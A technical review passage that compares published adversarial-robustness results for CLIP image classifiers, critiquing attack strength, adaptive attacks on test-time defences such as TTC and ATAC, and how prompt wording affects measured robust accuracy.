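| TGA-ZSR | 49.91% | 31.55% | 31.28% | 30.52% |
| Comp-TGA | 52.09% | 31.40% | 31.16% | 26.24% |
| UCAT | 54.17% | 32.20% | 31.41% | 30.58% |

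PMG-AFT's robust accuracy is 1.77 points higher than TeCoA's under PGD-100, but 7.00 points lower under CW and 10.86 points lower under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT is also about ten points more accurate on clean images, so it looks better on both clean and robust accuracy if only PGD-100 is reported. Under AutoAttack, that gain in clean accuracy comes with a loss of about eleven points in robust accuracy.

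The stronger attacks change the ranking because they lower some models' accuracy much more than others'. TeCoA, TGA-ZSR and UCAT lose less than two points between PGD-100 and AutoAttack. PMG-AFT loses 13.75 points, and more than two thirds of that drop appears when CW replaces PGD, which suggests the cross-entropy gradient is a poor guide for attacking this model.

The PCAM results hint at the reason. PMG-AFT scored 56.13% on clean PCAM images, 55.52% under PGD-100 and 14.26% under CW. PCAM has two classes, so the cross-entropy and Carlini–Wagner gradients have the same sign at every pixel, and in exact arithmetic the two attacks would make the same moves from the same starting point. The 41-point difference therefore suggests that the cross-entropy gradient was rounded to zero, although different attack settings could also explain it. Such rounding would occur only if PMG-AFT produced unusually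 large similarity gaps. Training with the unscaled softmax printed in Wang and colleagues' paper could have caused them, because a model can then lower its loss only by pushing the similarities far apart. This hypothesis does not explain why undefended CLIP also withstood PGD-10 on PCAM in Wang and colleagues' test.

FARE scores nearly the same under PGD-100 and CW, which use different losses, but about ten points lower under AutoAttack. Comp-TGA's score also drops under AutoAttack, but by less. The step size may explain these drops. Lu and colleagues used steps of 1/255 in an attack whose radius was also 1/255. Once a pixel value reaches the edge of its range, it can only be the original value, one level below it, or one level above it. A hundred such steps only move pixels between these three values, whereas the APGD attacks in AutoAttack can make finer changes because they halve their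 step size when progress stalls.

The training data matter as well. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned FARE on ImageNet and tested it on 15 datasets with two attacks, CW and AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 37.53% under one and 36.73% under the other. The labels on those two results are probably swapped, because the row for undefended CLIP labelled CW exactly repeats its AutoAttack scores from the main comparison. Either way, the FARE model trained on ImageNet doesn't collapse as the one trained on TinyImageNet does.

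UCAT's lead over TGA-ZSR in robust accuracy shrinks from 0.65 points under PGD-100 to 0.13 under CW and 0.06 under AutoAttack. The two are practically equal in robustness at this radius, so the reason to prefer UCAT is its clean accuracy, which is more than four points higher.

### Strong attacks that turn out weak

Lu and colleagues also tested models they had trained at 2/255 with two more attacks at that radius, CAA (Composite Adversarial Attack) and A³ (Adaptive Auto Attack), and described both as strong. Both are automated attacks from earlier work on ordinary classifiers. They were weaker than plain PGD-100 on the control, undefended CLIP, which kept 5.32% accuracy under CAA and 5.58% under A³, but 0.00% under PGD-100.

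| Model | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack | CAA | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 20.73% | 19.96% | 19.48% | 20.59% | 20.52% |
| FARE | 13.14% | 12.13% | 12.04% | 12.99% | 12.95% |
| PMG-AFT | 11.86% | 4.47% | 2.06% | 11.54% | 11.83% |
| TGA-ZSR | 20.02% | 19.86% | 12.30% | 14.72% | 19.64% |
| Comp-TGA | 18.84% | 18.21% | 11.87% | 12.48% | 18.44% |
| UCAT | 22.45% | 21.50% | 20.67% | 22.21% | 22.09% |

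PMG-AFT's robust accuracy is nearly six times as high under A³ as under AutoAttack. TGA-ZSR held up well at 1/255, but at this radius AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by almost eight points, and it falls from just behind TeCoA to seven points behind. Comp-TGA beats FARE by 5.70 points under PGD-100 but trails it by 0.17 points under AutoAttack. The names and reputations of the attacks don't help predict these differences, so the lowest score in each row is the safest estimate of robust accuracy.

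The same problem arises on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that each show several kinds of object. Lu and colleagues had the models name three categories per photograph and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. They attacked the models with CW, then with a PGD attack on all the correct labels at once, which they called stronger. At 4/255, every model scored higher under this PGD attack than under CW. Undefended CLIP scored 15.74 under PGD and 3.89 under CW. At 1/255, TeCoA scored 39.63 under PGD, higher than its 34.14 on unaltered photographs. An attack should not raise a model's score, so either parts of the attack counteracted each other or the table contains an error.

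### Two models under one name

Yu, Zhang and Xu tested TGA-ZSR before Lu and colleagues did, at 1/255 on the same 16 datasets. Their abstract reports a gain of 9.58 points over the best earlier method, which is the lead over PMG-AFT under PGD-100. Under AutoAttack the lead is 0.08 points. The two leads were measured on different networks, so the difference between them cannot be attributed to the stronger attack alone.

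The training loss includes a penalty, weighted by β, that keeps the new model's attention maps for clean images close to the original CLIP's. These maps show how strongly each part of an image matches the text. Yu, Zhang and Xu set β to 0.05 for PGD-100 and CW, and to 0.009 for AutoAttack.

| Model | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 28.06% | not reported | 26.55% |
| FARE | 18.25% | not reported | 19.78% |
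| PMG-AFT | 32.51% | 31.07% | 30.78% |
| TGA-ZSR, β = 0.05 | 42.09% | 40.50% | not reported |
| TGA-ZSR, β = 0.009 | not reported | not reported | 30.86% |

Sensitivity tests by Yu, Zhang and Xu show how much this change matters. Under PGD-100, TGA-ZSR averaged 31.58% with β at 0.03 and 31.71% without the penalty. A network with β at 0.009 would therefore probably score near 31.6%, and AutoAttack would have lowered its score by less than one point. How the 42.09% network performs under AutoAttack is unknown. The comparison by Lu and colleagues doesn't answer this, because their TGA-ZSR network had a clean accuracy of 49.91% and a PGD-100 score of 31.55%, close to the 49.96% and 31.71% of the version that Yu, Zhang and Xu trained without the penalty.

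There is some reason to doubt the 42.09%. When Yu, Zhang and Xu raised the weight of another penalty from 0.08 to 0.09, the PGD-100 average fell from 41.96% to 32.31%, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points. A real gain in robustness could be this sensitive to the penalty's weight, but the drop could also mean that a fault makes the attack fail in a narrow range of settings. The CW score of 40.50% is only weak evidence against such a fault. CW would reveal a vanished cross-entropy gradient, but with the same coarse steps it may miss whatever PGD-100 misses, as it did for FARE in Lu and colleagues' test. Yu, Zhang and Xu also write that their improvement "remains limited" under attacks such as AutoAttack.

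FARE's score in this table rises by 1.53 points from PGD-100 to AutoAttack. This can happen because AutoAttack doesn't include the PGD-100 run and may miss images on which PGD-100 succeeds. The PGD-100 score is therefore the tighter upper bound on FARE's robustness. Counting an image as robust only if it survived both attacks would have given FARE at most 18.25%.

In Yu, Zhang and Xu's table, PMG-AFT loses only 1.73 points between PGD-100 and AutoAttack, compared with about 14 points in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues. Its clean accuracy is 46.60% in the table, but 55.71% in Wang and colleagues' test and 53.72% in Lu and colleagues', so Yu, Zhang and Xu evidently tested a somewhat different network. Under AutoAttack, PMG-AFT beats TeCoA by 7.58 points in Wang and colleagues' test and by 4.23 in Yu, Zhang and Xu's, but trails it by 10.86 in Lu and colleagues'. Which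 method is better under a strong attack depends on which copies of the two models the testers trained.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) presents CAW, a method that gives more weight during training to attacked images on which the model assigns the correct class a low probability. On 15 datasets, excluding ImageNet, CAW scored 33.51% under AutoAttack, compared with 31.63% for TGA-ZSR and 31.55% for PMG-AFT. Naghavian and Tavassolipour took the baseline scores from Yu, Zhang and Xu's paper instead of rerunning the models. CAW's scores were only slightly higher under PGD-100 (34.91%) and CW (34.87%) than under AutoAttack.

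Naghavian and Tavassolipour leave TGA-ZSR out of their PGD-100 and CW comparisons. For CW, they say the earlier paper reported only undefended CLIP and PMG-AFT, but it also reported TGA-ZSR. On the same 15 datasets, TGA-ZSR's published scores average 42.98% under PGD-100 and 41.84% under CW, which are eight and seven points above CAW, respectively. TGA-ZSR therefore seems to rank above CAW under PGD-100 but below it under AutoAttack. However, the TGA-ZSR scores come from networks with different values of β, so this reversal is not evidence that either attack mismeasured a model's robustness.

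Copied scores caused another problem when Naghavian and Tavassolipour raised the attack radius. Averaged over 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, CAW scored 19.53% and PMG-AFT 19.27%. But PMG-AFT's average covers 16 datasets, including ImageNet, which CAW's leaves out. Without ImageNet, PMG-AFT averages 19.80%, slightly ahead of CAW. The attacks may also differ. Naghavian and Tavassolipour label the whole comparison PGD-100, but Yu, Zhang and Xu describe the attack behind the copied scores as PGD-2, which would be weaker.

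### What "AutoAttack" stands for

The AutoAttack software that Croce and Hein released has three preset versions, and a score labelled "AutoAttack" can come from any of them.

- The standard version runs the four attacks described earlier.
- The "plus" version adds APGD with the untargeted DLR loss and untargeted FAB, which makes six attacks.
- The "rand" version runs only APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with the untargeted DLR loss. Its intended use is against defences that behave randomly, so it averages each gradient over several random draws.

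Wang and colleagues used the standard version, as did Yu, Zhang and Xu, but Lu and colleagues used "rand". The CLIP models in these tests are not random, so the averaging in "rand" doesn't help, and "rand" leaves out the targeted attacks and the one attack that needs no gradients. Schlarmann and colleagues had raised the same objection to Mao and colleagues' tests of TeCoA.

Lu and colleagues' AutoAttack scores are therefore looser upper bounds on robust accuracy than the standard version would give. The reversal between PMG-AFT and TeCoA would probably remain under the standard version, since the targeted attacks would have to lower TeCoA's score by almost eleven points more than PMG-AFT's to undo it. UCAT's lead of 0.06 points over TGA-ZSR could easily disappear.

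Naghavian and Tavassolipour's AutoAttack setup is less clear. They write that they used PGD-100, AutoAttack and CW, each with a step size equal to the radius, but AutoAttack needs no such setting because its APGD attacks set their own step size. If they used anything other than the standard version of AutoAttack, CAW was tested differently from the baselines whose results they copied, and its lead of nearly two points under AutoAttack is unreliable.

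The name "AutoAttack" is also ambiguous for PCAM, which has only two classes, because neither form of the DLR loss works with so few. All four papers still report an AutoAttack score for PCAM, so the testers must have dropped or replaced part of the attack. This noticeably affects the averages. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, PMG-AFT's score on PCAM falls from 55.52% under PGD-100 to 7.41% under AutoAttack, which accounts for 3.0 of the 13.75 points that PMG-AFT loses on average.

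## Attacks built against defences that act at test time

A fine-tuned model such as TeCoA is a single network, so an attack on that network covers the whole classifier. A test-time defence keeps CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a step that alters the image or its embedding before CLIP chooses a category. An attacker can therefore target either plain CLIP or CLIP with the added step. Most published scores for these defences come from attacks on plain CLIP. When researchers attacked two of the complete systems, both lost most of their measured robustness.

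### How a test-time counterattack works

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed test-time counterattacks (TTC), which they describe as the first test-time defence for CLIP. When they added random noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 to images, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of clean images, and only stronger noise moved them more. They call this "false stability" and argue that PGD follows the pixel directions that change the embedding most, so random noise, which has almost no component in those directions, has little further effect. The argument applies to images that an attacker made by following the gradient of CLIP's loss, not to every image that CLIP misclassifies.

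TTC handles each image x as follows, with φ as the image encoder.

1. It adds random noise δ₀ of up to 4/255 to every pixel value.
2. It computes the drift, τ = ‖φ(x + δ₀) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖, which is the distance the embedding moved as a share of its length.
3. If τ is 0.2 or more, TTC treats the image as clean and stops, and CLIP classifies the noisy image.
4. If τ is below 0.2, TTC runs PGD with a different goal. It looks for the perturbation δ, within 4/255, that moves φ(x + δ) as far as possible from φ(x). The default is two steps.
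5. It averages the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, with a weight proportional to e²ʲ for step j, and CLIP classifies the image with this average added.

TTC's counterattack pushes a suspicious image away from its current embedding, on the assumption that this embedding is wrong. It uses neither a label nor the category sentences. If an embedding has length 10 and the noise moves it by 1.5, τ is 0.15 and the counterattack begins. If the noise moves it by 2.4, TTC stops at step 3. With two steps, the perturbations have weights of 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%, so the last one dominates.

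Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 datasets with PGD-10. The fine-tuned models in the table were trained at the same radius used in the test. TTE (test-time transformation ensembling) is an older defence that combines CLIP's predictions over flipped and cropped copies of the image.

| Classifier | Clean (1/255 setting) | Robust at 1/255 | Clean (4/255 setting) | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
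| Undefended CLIP | 61.51% | 2.70% | 61.51% | 0.09% |
| Random noise only | 61.61% | 3.86% | 61.61% | 0.06% |
| TTE | 61.79% | 33.28% | 61.79% | 7.79% |
| TTC | 59.75% | 39.17% | 55.99% | 20.63% |
| TeCoA | 40.25% | 26.54% | 35.57% | 10.03% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30% | 28.76% | 37.58% | 10.70% |
| FARE | 51.02% | 20.00% | 46.17% | 3.67% |

TTC appears to beat every fine-tuned model on clean and robust accuracy, without any training. Part of its loss in clean accuracy comes from the noise alone. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls from 85.12% to 81.18% with either TTC or random noise, so the counterattack almost never starts on clean images.

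Average robust accuracy at 1/255 rises with the threshold, from 4.56% at 0.05 to 18.14% at 0.1, 39.17% at 0.2 and 44.52% at 0.4, but clean accuracy falls to 47.75% at 0.4. At 0.05 the counterattack rarely begins, and robust accuracy is close to the figure for random noise. An attacker who can keep the drift above the threshold therefore faces a defence little better than random noise.

### Why an attack on plain CLIP is the wrong test

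Xing and colleagues assumed that the attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the user does to the image at test time. Their attacker maximises the loss of plain CLIP, L(φ(z), y), without using D, whereas the deployed system classifies φ(D(z)), where D(z) is the image after the defence has altered it. At a radius of 1/255, the attacker moves each pixel value by at most one step, and TTC then moves it by up to four. The resulting score is the share of images that CLIP classifies correctly after TTC has disturbed perturbations built against plain CLIP.

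Adversarial perturbations often stop working when the image or the target model changes. TTE only flips and crops the image, yet it raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 2.70% to 33.28%, although the result varied by about four points between runs. Images built to attack OpenFlamingo also failed to harm LLaVA.

Replacing PGD with AutoAttack doesn't solve the problem if AutoAttack also runs on plain CLIP. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that compares an image's drift under weak noise (4/255) with its drift under strong noise (32/255), then adds a counterattack of adjustable strength and finishes with TTE. Like Xing and colleagues, Deng and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. At an attack strength of 1/255, undefended CLIP's accuracy fell from 2.70% under PGD-10 to 0.07% under AutoAttack, while accuracy with FPT-Noise rose from 55.11%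 to 56.86%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to AutoAttack's larger effect on the length of the embedding, which one part of their defence uses as a signal, so the attack is easier to detect and undo.

### What an adaptive attack adds

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. The need for such attacks was clear before anyone defended CLIP at test time. Xing and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and others, 2022), a study of conventional image classifiers, for the point that an attack built for a test-time defence can get round it.

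The basic change is to put the defence into the objective, so that the attacker maximises L(φ(D(z)), y) instead of L(φ(z), y). Each step then takes into account what the defence will do to the image. With TTC this is awkward, because D itself runs a gradient search, and the attacker has to calculate how the outcome of that search changes with the image. Xing and colleagues suggested replacing the search with a single step,

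D(z) ≈ z + δ₀ + η∇‖φ(z + δ₀) − φ(z)‖,

where η is the step size and the gradient is with respect to the noise. They wrote that an attacker might break TTC in this way, but they reported no results, either in the paper or in its supplement.

Randomness is another obstacle. TTC draws new noise every time, so a gradient for one draw may be misleading for the next. Attackers can address this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Suppose that, for one pixel, the gradient across draws follows a normal distribution with a mean of +0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign 54% of the time, while the average of 100 draws has the right sign 84% of the time. PGD uses only the sign, so averaging can make an almost useless attack effective, but it also multiplies the computation for each step by the number of draws.

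Finally, some steps have no useful gradient. TTC's threshold is a switch that a tiny change to the image almost never flips, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. During the search, the attacker can replace the switch with a smooth curve, such as the sigmoid of 40 × (0.2 − τ), where τ is the drift. This curve equals 0.5 at the threshold, about 0.98 when the drift is 0.1 below it and about 0.02 when it is 0.1 above. The tester should still score the finished images on the defence with its original switch.

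When a defence has a switch, the attacker can also choose whether to keep the defence from starting and fool plain CLIP, or let the defence start and fool the complete system.

### A defence that did better under attack

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) tested both strategies. The paper's defence, Augmentation-based Test-time Adversarial Correction (ATAC), corrects the embedding and leaves the image unchanged. It makes five altered copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction, and computes the difference between the original's embedding and each copy's. If the five differences point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity to their mean above 0.85, ATAC treats the image as attacked and shifts its embedding by seven times the mean difference.

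The sign in the printed formula conflicts with Su and Balogh's reasoning. They argue that rotation weakens an attack, so the rotated copies should lie closer to the correct category than the original does, and the correction should move the embedding towards them. But they define each difference as the original minus the copy and then add it, which moves the embedding away from the copies. Either the sign is a misprint or ATAC works for a reason other than the one they give. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should check the sign first.

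ATAC's main result is 80.94% robust accuracy on 13 datasets at 4/255, under PGD-10 run on plain CLIP. The best competing defence that Su and Balogh tested scored 33.05%. But ATAC's clean accuracy on the same datasets is 60.20%, and true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so at least 20 points of the 80.94% reflect a weakness in the attack.

On Country211, a set of photographs sorted by country, ATAC correctly classifies 16.45% of clean images and 65.55% of attacked ones. Undefended CLIP correctly classifies only 15.25% of the clean images, so its knowledge of the photographs can't explain the gain under attack. Su and Balogh suggest that the gain comes from the attacker, who knows the correct label and pushes the embedding away from it. ATAC estimates the direction of that push and reverses it, which recovers information about the label even for photographs that CLIP gets wrong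 without an attack.

They tested this explanation on six datasets by varying how much the attack depends on the correct label.

| Attack on plain CLIP | ATAC's accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 81.36% |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 88.74% |
| PGD that stops as soon as plain CLIP is wrong | 54.13% |
| PGD that moves the embedding away from the original, without a label | 37.51% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong category | 35.44% |

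The results support the explanation. ATAC's accuracy falls by more than half, to 35.44%, when the attacker aims at a wrong category, even though the attacker still knows nothing about ATAC. Su and Balogh point out that this accuracy matches or beats what most rival defences achieve under the ordinary attack. In that comparison, ATAC faces a test chosen to expose its weakness while its rivals face a generic one, but neither figure is necessarily a worst case.

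ATAC's 98.25% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 127.5/255 is the clearest evidence that plain PGD doesn't measure its robustness. At that radius, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey image. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so ATAC's true robust accuracy there can't be much above 10%.

ATAC's accuracy under attack also rises with the radius, although its settings stay the same. Under PGD-10, its average accuracy on the 13 datasets is 59.99% at 1/255 and 80.94% at 4/255. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, its average on six datasets rises from 55.25% to 78.57%. True robust accuracy can't rise with the radius, so the higher figures are poor estimates of robustness at 4/255.

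FPT-Noise shows the same symptom to a lesser degree, with higher accuracy under attack than on clean images. For CLIP's ResNet-50 version, Deng and colleagues report average accuracy over 16 datasets of 57.36% under PGD-10 and 55.20% on clean images. This two-point gap is too large to blame on sampling. TTC's robust accuracy on PCAM also exceeds its clean accuracy, at 52.85% against 52.73%, but the difference is within its variation between runs.

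### Attacking the complete systems

Su and Balogh built two adaptive attacks, Lure and Avoid, against each of ATAC and TTC, all at 4/255. Lure encourages the defence to start and maximises the loss of the complete system. Avoid tries to keep the defence from starting and maximises the loss of plain CLIP. The Lure attack on TTC follows the approach sketched by Xing and colleagues and adds a term that lowers the drift. The averages below are calculated from the six rows, because some of the printed averages don't match them. For example, the printed average for ATAC under plain PGD is 76.67%, but the rows give 79.67%.

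| Dataset | TTC, plain PGD | TTC, Lure | TTC, Avoid | ATAC, plain PGD | ATAC, Lure | ATAC, Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.06% | 0.83% | 1.67% | 86.27% | 5.83% | 11.25% |
| Caltech256 | 27.25% | 4.58% | 8.75% | 90.86% | 15.83% | 47.50% |
| OxfordPets | 24.64% | 0.00% | 1.67% | 87.46% | 10.83% | 45.83% |
| StanfordCars | 12.84% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 70.80% | 4.17% | 18.33% |
| EuroSAT | 13.57% | 0.83% | 1.67% | 66.57% | 6.25% | 9.17% |
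| DTD | 11.40% | 0.42% | 0.83% | 76.06% | 3.33% | 15.42% |
| Average | 16.46% | 1.11% | 2.43% | 79.67% | 7.71% | 24.58% |

Su and Balogh acknowledge that both defences lose about nine tenths of their measured robustness to Lure, but they emphasise that ATAC keeps more than TTC and describe what remains as "nontrivial". They say Lure works because its perturbations survive flipping and rotation, so the altered copies of an image are also wrong and no longer point towards the correct category.

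Avoid is weaker against both defences. For ATAC, Su and Balogh explain this by a conflict between the attack's two goals, fooling the classifier and keeping the correction from starting. Pushing an image away from its correct label makes the five differences line up, which starts the correction. Without this conflict, Avoid should be strong, because it would only have to fool plain CLIP, which is easy to fool.

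The remaining 7.71% is an upper bound, and probably a loose one. The adaptive attacks took ten steps with a fixed step size of 1/255, which is a weak test even for an ordinary network. Su and Balogh also seem to have used few images, because all 24 adaptive scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 240. At an accuracy of 8%, 240 images per dataset give a standard error of about 1.8 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the average of six. These errors are small compared with the losses of 50 to 80 points, but they make differences of a point or two between defences unreliable.

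Another weakness of the TTC result is that Su and Balogh list TTC's counterattack limit as 2/255 in their adaptive test, whereas Xing and colleagues use 4/255. If the defence itself ran with the lower limit, they tested a weaker TTC than the published one. If only the attacker's imitation of the defence used it, a more faithful imitation might have lowered the score further. Either way, TTC needs a retest with the published settings before anyone can call 1.11% its robust accuracy.

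The version of PMG-AFT, a fine-tuned model, in Su and Balogh's tables averages 7.59% under PGD-10 on the same six datasets at 4/255. The attacker in that test has full knowledge of the model. ATAC leads PMG-AFT by 72 points under plain PGD, but by almost nothing once ATAC's attacker also has full knowledge. ATAC still has much higher clean accuracy on these datasets, 57.34% compared with 34.13%. Whether ATAC keeps an overall advantage depends on how far a stronger attack would lower each method's robust accuracy.

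### Settings that follow the radius

TTC runs two counterattack steps when the test radius is 1/255 and five when it is 4/255. Xing and colleagues increased the number because perturbations at the larger radius need more steps to undo. TTC's results at the two radii are therefore for two different defences. It loses 1.76 points of clean accuracy on average with two steps and 5.52 with five.

Some datasets lose much more clean accuracy than the average. On ImageNet, clean accuracy is 59.69% without the defence, 49.39% with two steps and 34.00% with five. On OxfordPets, five steps lower it by 22.74 points. The published supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* attributes the ImageNet loss to the threshold of 0.2. Clean ImageNet images drift less under noise than clean images from other datasets, so more of them fall below the threshold and undergo a counterattack they don't need.

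In practice, the defender does not know which radius the attacker chose. A user of TTC has to pick one number of steps for all images, and so cannot get both the clean accuracy of the two-step version and the 4/255 robustness of the five-step version. Xing and colleagues say that the right number is difficult to choose when the attack strength is unknown, and recommend no more than three steps. They also found that too many steps lower accuracy on images attacked at 1/255. A fair report of TTC would use the same number of steps to measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy at every radius.

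Changing a defence's settings along with the attack radius can also hide the warning signs described earlier. TTC's accuracy on EuroSAT rises from 12.19% at 1/255 to 13.57% at 4/255. For a fixed classifier this would suggest a weak attack, but here the defence changed too, so the rise alone doesn't show whether the attack is weak.

Deng and colleagues criticise TTC for using different numbers of steps at different radii, and they use two steps at every radius from 1/255 to 8/255. Researchers also fine-tune separate models for different radii, but those models have distinct names, such as TeCoA2 and TeCoA4, while "TTC" refers to both the two-step and the five-step version.

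### Does it help if the attacker doesn't know the defence?

Defenders respond to adaptive attacks by arguing that, although CLIP's weights are public, an attacker may not know what a particular user does to an image before classifying it. Xing and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both state this assumption explicitly. Two later methods define the attack in the same way, as a search for the image that maximises plain CLIP's loss. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds random sideways directions and momentum to TTC's search and measures the drift over several noise samples instead of one. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) runs the counterattack on several altered copies of the image and combines the predictions. Some defenders also assume that the attacker doesn't know the wording of the category sentences.

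The assumption can be realistic, since someone who posts an altered photograph online to fool any system built on CLIP may know nothing about the filters in use. A defence that stops such attacks is useful even if an informed attacker can break it. But a claim of robustness to uninformed attackers covers all of them, so the tests should include the strongest attacks they could use, not only PGD-10 with the correct label.

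TTC does badly on this broader test. Deng and colleagues attacked plain CLIP with AutoAttack at 1/255, without using any knowledge of TTC, and TTC's average robust accuracy was 6.89%, compared with 39.17% under PGD-10. Kim and Um compared a one-step attack at 1/255 with a 100-step attack at 4/255 on Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects. TTC fell from 78.8% to 26.3%, while their own method fell only from 82.0% to 80.6%. Because both the radius and the number of steps changed, the comparison doesn't show which of them hurt TTC.

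The threshold is the most likely reason that TTC collapses under AutoAttack. When Deng and colleagues replaced FPT-Noise's threshold rule with TTC's, FPT-Noise's score dropped from 56.86% to 10.38% under AutoAttack, but only from 55.11% to 46.72% under PGD-10. AutoAttack images apparently don't show enough false stability to trigger the counterattack. If so, false stability would be characteristic of images made by PGD on CLIP's loss, the case Xing and colleagues analysed, and an attacker could get past the threshold without knowing it exists.

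Later work doesn't settle whether random noise moves the embeddings of attacked images more or less than those of clean ones. Jiang and colleagues write that attacked images move more, and partly credit this observation to Xing and colleagues, who reported the opposite for weak noise. Their printed formula gives the strongest counterattack to images that move least, which fits Xing and colleagues' finding but contradicts Jiang and colleagues' own explanation. Kim and Um use random alterations such as blur, colour changes and noise, and find that embeddings move more as the attack gets stronger. These observations may all be correct for the attacks and alterations tested. But if the direction of the difference depends on the method, a detector tuned on one kind of attack is a weak basis for a claim about all uninformed attackers.

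The AutoAttack comparison by Deng and colleagues includes Hedge Defense, an older method that alters every image in 20 steps, as a baseline. Its clean and robust accuracy exactly match those of undefended CLIP on all 16 datasets, so the defence probably wasn't running. Its 0.07% robust accuracy is therefore not evidence that AutoAttack defeats it.

The secrecy that the reply depends on is also weak. Xing and colleagues published their method, default settings and code, so an attacker who suspects a test-time defence has a short list of candidates to try. Su and Balogh count the time needed to attack ATAC as a further protection, because an adaptive attack on it takes about 0.65 seconds per image, compared with roughly 0.15 or less for TTC. At 0.65 seconds per image, an attacker with the same hardware can process a thousand images in about eleven minutes.

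Hiding the defence from the attacker also makes comparisons with fine-tuned models unfair. Xing and colleagues compared TTC's 39.17% with TeCoA's 26.54%, but they attacked TeCoA with full knowledge of its weights and TTC without knowledge of the counterattack. The same mismatch affects their tests of TTC combined with fine-tuned models, in which adding TTC raised FARE from 20.00% to 33.85% and TeCoA from 26.54% to 29.06%. To compare the two kinds of defence when the attacker knows about neither, a tester would attack the original CLIP and test both defences on the resulting images. TeCoA would probably lose much less accuracy than it does under a direct attack. To compare them when the attacker knows about both, the tester would attack each complete system, as Su and Balogh did for TTC and ATAC.

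## How the wording of the classes changes the score

Some defenders assume that the attacker doesn't know which sentences CLIP compares an image with. How much that secrecy protects depends on what the sentences do. Write u for the image embedding and wₖ for the embedding of the sentence for class k, both scaled to length 1. CLIP's logit for class k is 100 × (u · wₖ), so the sentences supply the weights of a linear classifier that sits on top of the image encoder. CLIP prefers class y to class j when

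u · (w_y − w_j) > 0.

A prompt template is a sentence with a gap for the class name, such as "a photo of a {class}". A new template changes every wₖ, which moves the boundary between every pair of classes. It also changes u · (w_y − w_j), which the attacker tries to make negative for some class j. In the invented example, the cat photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to "cat" and 0.24 to "dog". If another template changed these to 0.26 and 0.25, CLIP would still classify the photograph as "cat", but the attacker would have to close a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.03.

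Some changes of wording hardly matter. If changing the template added the same vector to every wₖ, that vector would cancel out of the differences w_y − w_j, and the predictions would stay the same. Replacing "photo" with "image" probably comes close to this. "A toy {class}" may change the predictions more, since a toy frog and a toy lorry have more in common than a frog and a lorry.

### One template or many

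Xing and colleagues classify with a single template, "a photo of" followed by the class name, and PMG-AFT also uses one template. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann and colleagues put each class name into a predefined set of templates, encode the resulting sentences and average the embeddings for each class.

The averaged classifier is still linear, with one weight vector per class. The attacker computes the averages once, and every later step takes the same amount of computation as with a single template. However, averaging changes the boundaries the attack has to cross.

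Predictions can also change depending on whether the tester rescales the average of each class's sentence vectors to length 1. The average of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. Suppose an image has an average similarity of 0.25 to the sentences of each of two classes. If the first class has two sentences with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the second has two with 0.9, rescaling gives the image scores of about 0.264 and 0.256. That difference comes only from how varied the sentences are, and it is about a quarter of the gap between "cat" and "dog" in the invented example.

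### Three wordings in one test

The defender's training, the attacker's optimisation and the final prediction can each use a different wording of the classes. FARE has no training wording because its loss uses no text. The table shows the possible combinations for a defence trained with wording A, where B is any other wording.

| Attacker's wording | Prediction wording | What the robust accuracy estimates |
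|---|---|---|
| A | A | Worst-case accuracy with the training wording |
| B | B | Worst-case accuracy with a new wording |
| A | B | Accuracy against an attacker who expects the training wording |
| B | A | Accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know the training wording |

An attack meant to estimate worst-case accuracy has to use the same class wording as the classifier. An attack that uses different wording still gives an upper bound on that accuracy, but usually a looser one. A careful tester can run attacks with several wordings and count an image as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly after every attack.

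### What a wrong guess costs the attacker

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, measured how robust accuracy changes when the attack and the prediction use different wordings. They made predictions with six wordings, attacked through each of the same six with PGD-100, and averaged the robust accuracy over 11 datasets. Two of the wordings put random letters or digits in front of the class name. The caption calls the model pre-trained CLIP, but the scores match those of their TeCoA-trained ViT-B/32 at 4/255, where undefended CLIP would score close to zero.

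| Prediction wording | Attacker uses the same wording | Attacker uses "a photo of a" | Attacker uses random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 9.97% | 10.47% | 12.18% |
| "a photo of a" | 10.40% | 10.40% | 13.61% |
| "an image of a" | 10.42% | 10.47% | 13.40% |
| "this is a photo of a" | 10.61% | 10.55% | 13.81% |
| Random letters | 8.53% | 9.72% | 8.53% |
| Random digits | 9.40% | 10.16% | 11.07% |

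The matched attack, which uses the same wording as the classifier, was the strongest for five of the six wordings. For the sixth, "this is a photo of a", the attack using "a photo of a" was stronger by 0.06 points. A bad guess at the classifier's wording weakened the attack considerably, and attacking with random letters raised the measured accuracy of the ordinary templates by about three points, or 30%.

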